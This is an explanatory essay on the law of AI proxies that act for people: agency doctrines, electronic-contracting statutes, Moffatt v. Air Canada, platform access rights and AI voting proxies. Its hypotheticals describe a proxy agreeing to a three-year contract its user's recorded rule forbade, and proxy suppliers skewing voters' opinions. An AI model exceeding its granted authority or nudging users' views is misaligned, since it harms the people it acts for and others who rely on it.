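Apparent authority protects the recipient. Suppose the company tells its suppliers that the lead's proxy handles orders, but privately limits it to $1,000. If the proxy orders $5,000 of services, the supplier can hold the company to the order, provided the company's own words or conduct gave the supplier good reason to think the proxy could place it. A proxy can't acquire authority just by claiming to have it. If the company withdraws the proxy's permission without telling the suppliers, they may still be entitled to rely on it.

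Under a related rule, estoppel, a person can be liable for a deal they never gave any sign of authorising. The rule applies if they carelessly let someone believe the deal was made on their behalf, or knew of that belief and did nothing to correct it, and the other person lost out by relying on it. A lead who discovers that the proxy has promised a client a fix by Friday should therefore correct the promise at once.

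A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that this binds the principal as if the agent had been authorized all along. But the principal has to know what they are approving. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a conscious decision and full knowledge of the relevant events. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) describes a company that escaped liability for a marketing firm's unlawful text messages because it didn't know about the violation and had no reason to investigate. By the same reasoning, a lead who clicks "approve all" on a list of forty replies has arguably not ratified an unusual term in one of them.

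### Why the proxy is not a legal agent

These rules assume that the agent is a person or an organisation. Desai and Riedl point out that agency requires consent from both sides, which software can't give, and that the law disciplines agents with penalties, which don't deter software. A human agent who exceeds their authority may be liable for the loss, and one who conceals whom they are working for becomes a party to the contract, so the recipient has somebody to sue. A proxy has no money and can't be a party to a contract or a lawsuit, so the loss falls on the people involved.

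Courts may still apply some of these ideas by analogy. A court could ask what the company led a supplier to believe, and the question would be much the same whether the company had referred the supplier to a clerk or a program.

Desai and Riedl also see an advantage in software, because developers can make it disclose whom it acts for and the limits of its authority. With a human agent, the recipient often has to trust the agent's own account of those limits. Every message from the lead's proxy could state, for example, that it may order services for up to $10,000 a year, for at most one year.

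### Contracts made by machines

Electronic commerce laws avoid the question of consent by treating the software as a tool. The main American example is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act covers "electronic agents", programs that act or respond without a person reviewing what they do. Despite the name, the official comments class such a program as a tool of its user.

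Two of these programs can make a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or what terms they agreed to. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* contains this rule in almost the same words. A contract normally requires human intention, and according to the comments, that intention comes from people's decisions to program and use the machine.

The drafters mostly had simple programs in mind, such as one that reorders stock when it runs low. They recognised that AI might eventually let machines act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition.

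UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, takes a similar approach in the Model Law on Automated Contracting that it adopted in 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. This one lets the parties to a contract agree on who is responsible for a system's actions. Otherwise, each action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits. For a proxy used in someone's job, these factors will usually point to the employer.

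Desai and Riedl explain that if principals could keep their profitable contracts and disown the others, nobody could safely deal with their agents. That is a good reason to hold people to bad deals as well as good ones. Disowning a deal would be especially tempting with a proxy, because the lead could always say that the proxy had predicted wrongly.

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* covers dealings between two or more people, so it doesn't apply to acts a person performs alone, such as making a will. It wouldn't make a proxy's prediction about life support count as the patient's decision.

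### When the proxy agrees to the wrong thing

People who make a mistake while dealing with a company's program get more protection than the company does. Under the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, someone who orders 1,000 items instead of 100 can cancel if the program gave them no chance to correct the error. They must report it promptly and return the goods without having benefited from them. If the company's program makes the error, the company usually has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Its chances are better if the other side had reason to know something was wrong.

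UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule for unexpected actions. The other party can't rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

The first condition, that the answer was unexpected, is hard to apply to proxies. If the developer has told the lead that one answer in ten will be wrong, the lead expected errors in general but not this one. UNCITRAL's guide to the law says that information about how the system works can be relevant but may not be decisive. If the company used an accuracy figure to justify buying the proxy, that figure might later weaken its argument that a wrong answer was unexpected. The second condition could help the company if the proxy displays its confidence, because a supplier who sees 0.55 next to an acceptance has some reason to doubt that the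 lead agrees.

A business may also choose to honour its software's mistakes. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. He charged what the tools had quoted and kept testing them to prevent further errors.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal issued an early ruling on a chatbot's mistake. While booking flights after a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it, and the airline refused the refund.

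Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received about $651 in damages, for a total of $812 with interest and fees.

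The principle that a company can't blame its chatbot would apply equally to an employer that lets a proxy answer customers. But Business Law Today notes that the Air Canada decision did not come from a court, and several of the tribunal's reasons apply poorly to a proxy. The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care and reasonable reliance. It found the duty in the relationship between a business and its customer, and a colleague who asks the lead's proxy for an opinion might not be owed the same duty. Reliance is also less reasonable if the proxy labels its answer as a forecast, whereas Air Canada's chatbot was stating the airline's own policy.

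The ruling also leaves open how much a disclaimer would help. Air Canada referred to its contract terms but never supplied the relevant ones, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether they protected the airline.

In 2025, the European Law Institute adopted model rules for AI assistants that make consumer contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that companies could put in their own agreements. The institute had not approved the draft of 28 May 2026.

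### Duties to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to produce a realistic imitation of a real person's face or voice generally has to disclose this. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both duties apply from 2 August 2026. They matter for a proxy that writes to colleagues or appears in meetings, but the first doesn't cover its exchanges with the lead's coding agents, because they aren't people.

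A notice that a message comes from AI doesn't identify whom the proxy acts for or what it may agree to. These facts matter more in agency law than whether the message comes from AI, because the supplier needs them to judge whether the buyer can pay. UNCITRAL considered writing its own disclosure rule but left the matter to other laws. Its guide lists information that such laws might require, including who deployed a system, how it has been operating and whether it has malfunctioned.

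### A contract the lead would have refused

Suppose the company gives the lead's proxy access to email and tells suppliers they can settle routine orders with it. The lead may buy services for up to $10,000 a year. A supplier offers time zone data for $6,000 a year, with a minimum term of three years. The lead never commits the company for more than one year, and the record contains this rule. The proxy replies "Agreed", and the lead finds out a week later. The company would have paid $6,000 for one year but now faces a bill of $18,000.

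In this purchase, the company is the legal principal and the lead is its agent, so the proxy stands in for someone who already acts for the company. The company probably has to honour the deal because it deployed the proxy, benefits from it and told suppliers to use it, and the supplier could not have known the lead's private rule. The lead normally owes the supplier nothing, because the supplier knew it was selling to the company.

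Changing one fact can move the loss to someone else. The outcomes below are likely but not certain, and they would vary between countries.

| Changed fact | Who probably bears the loss | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier knew that the lead refuses long contracts | The supplier, if the company can cancel for mistake | Earlier emails between them |
| The reply said "forecast, not an acceptance" | The supplier, because there was no contract | The message exactly as the supplier received it |
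| The lead connected the proxy to email against company policy | The company, which may then have a claim against the lead | Permission settings, with dates and the name of whoever changed them |
| The model referred the offer to the lead, but the software sent "Agreed" | The company, which may then have a claim against the developer | The model's original output and the log of sent messages |
| The lead read the exchange and kept using the service | The company, with little chance of cancelling | When the lead opened the message, and later use of the service |

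In the third case, the supplier can probably rely on the acceptance because it came from the email account of someone the company had put in charge of buying. Between the company and the lead, however, the American Law Institute's rules require human agents to stay within their actual authority, and the lead had no permission to pass that authority to software.

The fourth case is plausible, since TeaParty's software can record "Approved" when its proxy has returned no text. But the company may struggle to recover its money. Desai and Riedl expect providers' terms to disclaim perfect operation, as ordinary software terms do. UNCITRAL's model law leaves any claim against a provider to other law. A claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs, has its own difficulties. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI weakens the connection between what people intend and what a system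 does.

A dispute with the developer would often turn on which entries the software retrieved. If the lead never recorded the one-year rule, the developer has a good defence. If the lead did record it, either the search failed to retrieve it or the model misapplied it. The entry also needs a reliable date, because anyone stuck with a bad contract has a motive to say they would have refused it. The company should secure access to the retrieval logs when it buys the proxy because, as UNCITRAL notes, a provider may be able to keep information about its system confidential.

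Even with these logs, the proxy's average accuracy would matter little. Whether the supplier had good reason to rely on this particular acceptance matters more, even if the proxy predicts the lead's answers correctly 99% of the time.

### A right to act through a proxy

A website can block a proxy even if the account holder has authorised it. Zhang and Xu (2026) argue in *Delegation Rights* that account holders should have a limited right to use a proxy. Someone who may book a flight through their own account could have software book it for them. They could revoke the permission at any time, and the software could do only what they could do by hand. The right wouldn't allow the software to bypass security, ignore limits on traffic or expose other people's data.

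Users spend time teaching a proxy how they want to use a service, and developers adapt their software to the service. The argument is mainly that both will put in less effort from the start if the platform can later shut the proxy out or charge for letting it stay. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

Zhang and Xu also explain why platforms object to automated users. They can overload a service, make fraud harder to detect, reveal other people's information, leave people unsure whether they are talking to a human, and bypass advertisements and rankings. The last objection is more about protecting the platform's income than its users, though a platform could reply that the income pays for the service.

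| Who decides | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | It can block unsafe software | It can also block useful software, which discourages investment |
| The user | Users and developers can invest with confidence | Developers don't pay for all the harm their software causes, so they spend too little on safety |
| A certification scheme | Software that meets the standard gets access, and platforms can refuse the rest | The scheme can make mistakes |

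Zhang and Xu favour certification. In their simulations it wastes less of the possible benefit than either alternative, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the model rather than estimating them from real disputes. They accept that platforms should have more control where privacy or system stability matters most.

Desai and Riedl, by contrast, count the seller's power to refuse as a safeguard against runaway purchases, because no software can buy anything without the seller's cooperation. The two positions are compatible if a seller has to give a reason for refusing, such as a suspicious order for a thousand pizzas.

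The proposed certification requirements cover authorisation, security, privacy and audits, but not whether a proxy represents its user accurately. This is a large gap for a proxy that imitates someone, because it could meet every requirement and still tell the user's friends things the user would never say. Online shops may not mind, because a proxy's mistakes there mostly affect its own user. Social networks have a stronger case for refusing such proxies, because the friends are affected too.

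### Political proxies

Voting is a harder case than shopping because a wrong vote affects everyone and can't be taken back. The argument for letting proxies vote starts with how little voters can currently tell their governments. They choose between a few candidates every few years and perhaps answer some yes-or-no ballot questions, and politicians guess what else they want. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), a book excerpt, imagines a proxy that learns a person's political views and asks them when it is unsure. At first it would only advise them. Later, it might vote on their behalf on hundreds of questions, or debate legislation with millions of other proxies.

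The strongest form of this argument is about equality. People with money and free time have more political influence, partly because they are more likely to vote. If everyone had an equally good proxy, someone with two jobs could have as much say on a zoning rule as a retired lawyer. Proxies could also choose between many versions of a proposal, so a popular idea wouldn't fail because of one badly worded clause. Since elected representatives already make most decisions without consulting voters, a proxy that knows a voter's views might be an improvement.

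#### Votes that nobody else can cast

Shareholders can already appoint a proxy to vote their shares, and the American Law Institute's agency rules cover this. But under the same body of law, if an act can't be delegated, an agent's performance of it doesn't count as the principal's. So where the law requires citizens to cast their own ballots, a proxy's vote doesn't count, even if it matches what the citizen would have chosen.

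Legislators could change that law, so supporters can fairly ask what purpose it serves. One purpose is to keep votes secret. The logs that would settle a contract dispute would, in an election, show how each person voted, and somebody could use them to bribe or threaten voters. Keeping the logs on the voter's own device would reduce this risk but make errors harder to investigate.

#### Legitimacy

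Another objection is that voting does more than report an existing preference. AI Frontiers raises this itself, following Aristotle's idea that people form their political views through education, discussion and debate. If a voter has never formed a view, a proxy that predicts one isn't representing anything the voter thinks. A similar objection applies to treating a predicted medical choice as the patient's own.

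Supporters can reply that nobody has time to form a view on most of what a government does, so the realistic alternative to a proxy's view is often no view at all. This is fair for minor questions. But elected representatives have to defend their decisions in public and can lose their seats, whereas no identifiable person would have to defend the result of millions of private proxies' answers. Voters could dismiss their own proxies, but only if they noticed a problem, and few Habermolt users ever revised what their agents had submitted.

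#### Manipulation

A company that supplies proxies to millions of voters, or anyone who hacked it, could strongly influence an election without altering any votes, by changing how proxies describe a ballot question or which questions they refer to their users. The experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that users' own opinions might then shift in the same direction, even if they had been warned.

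Competing suppliers and independent audits would help. Desai and Riedl also want developers to build in something like a human agent's duty of loyalty, the duty to put the principal's interests first. But a bias too small to detect in one person's proxy could still decide a close vote, so voters' satisfaction with their own proxies would be little reassurance.

#### Errors that point the same way

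If proxies tend to make the same mistake, their errors won't cancel out across millions of votes the way mistakes in opposite directions would.

Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, describe this with a simple formula. A proxy's expected estimate of a person's view is

E[θ′] = λθ + (1 − λ)μ.

Here θ is the person's real view, μ is the model's default estimate for people in general, and λ, between 0 and 1, grows as the person reveals more. If someone's support for a policy is 80 out of 100, the default is 50 and λ is 0.6, the proxy will estimate their support at 68 on average. Everyone's proxy is pulled towards the same 50, so adding more voters doesn't remove the error.

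Consider a ballot measure with a million voters, 52% of whom support it, and two kinds of proxy.

| | Balanced errors | Errors that lean towards "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters whose proxies vote "no" | 10% | 10% |
| Opponents whose proxies vote "yes" | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong votes | 100,000 | 61,600 |
| Share of "yes" votes | 51.6% | 47.8% |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

The proxies whose errors lean toward one side are more accurate on average, but they reverse the result, so an election authority that approved proxies by average accuracy would choose the wrong ones.

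The formula also implies that proxies serve people with unusual views less well. In the model used by Chen and colleagues, revealing more information takes effort, so people whose views are close to the proxy's default assumption reveal nothing and lose little. People with unusual views have to work harder, and they still never reveal enough to remove the pull toward that assumption. The model has only two people, who make one decision by averaging their proxies' views. In that setting, the decision is never closer to what the two want overall than it would be if they took part directly, though the time saved can make up for this.

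A richer record can reduce the shared error, as it did in Park and colleagues' simulations. Officials could also ask a random sample of 10,000 people to vote for themselves and compare the results with the proxies' votes. The margin of error would be about one percentage point, small enough to reveal the 4.2-point gap in the example. But if officials then corrected the outcome to match the sample, the sample would in effect decide the vote and the proxies would add little.

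A proxy that only advises avoids some of these problems, because the voter still casts every vote. It could point out which of thirty ballot measures affect things the voter has said they care about, and ask for the voter's own view before offering a prediction. This wouldn't allow hundreds of votes a year, since the voter would still have to fill in each ballot, and some risk of manipulation would remain.
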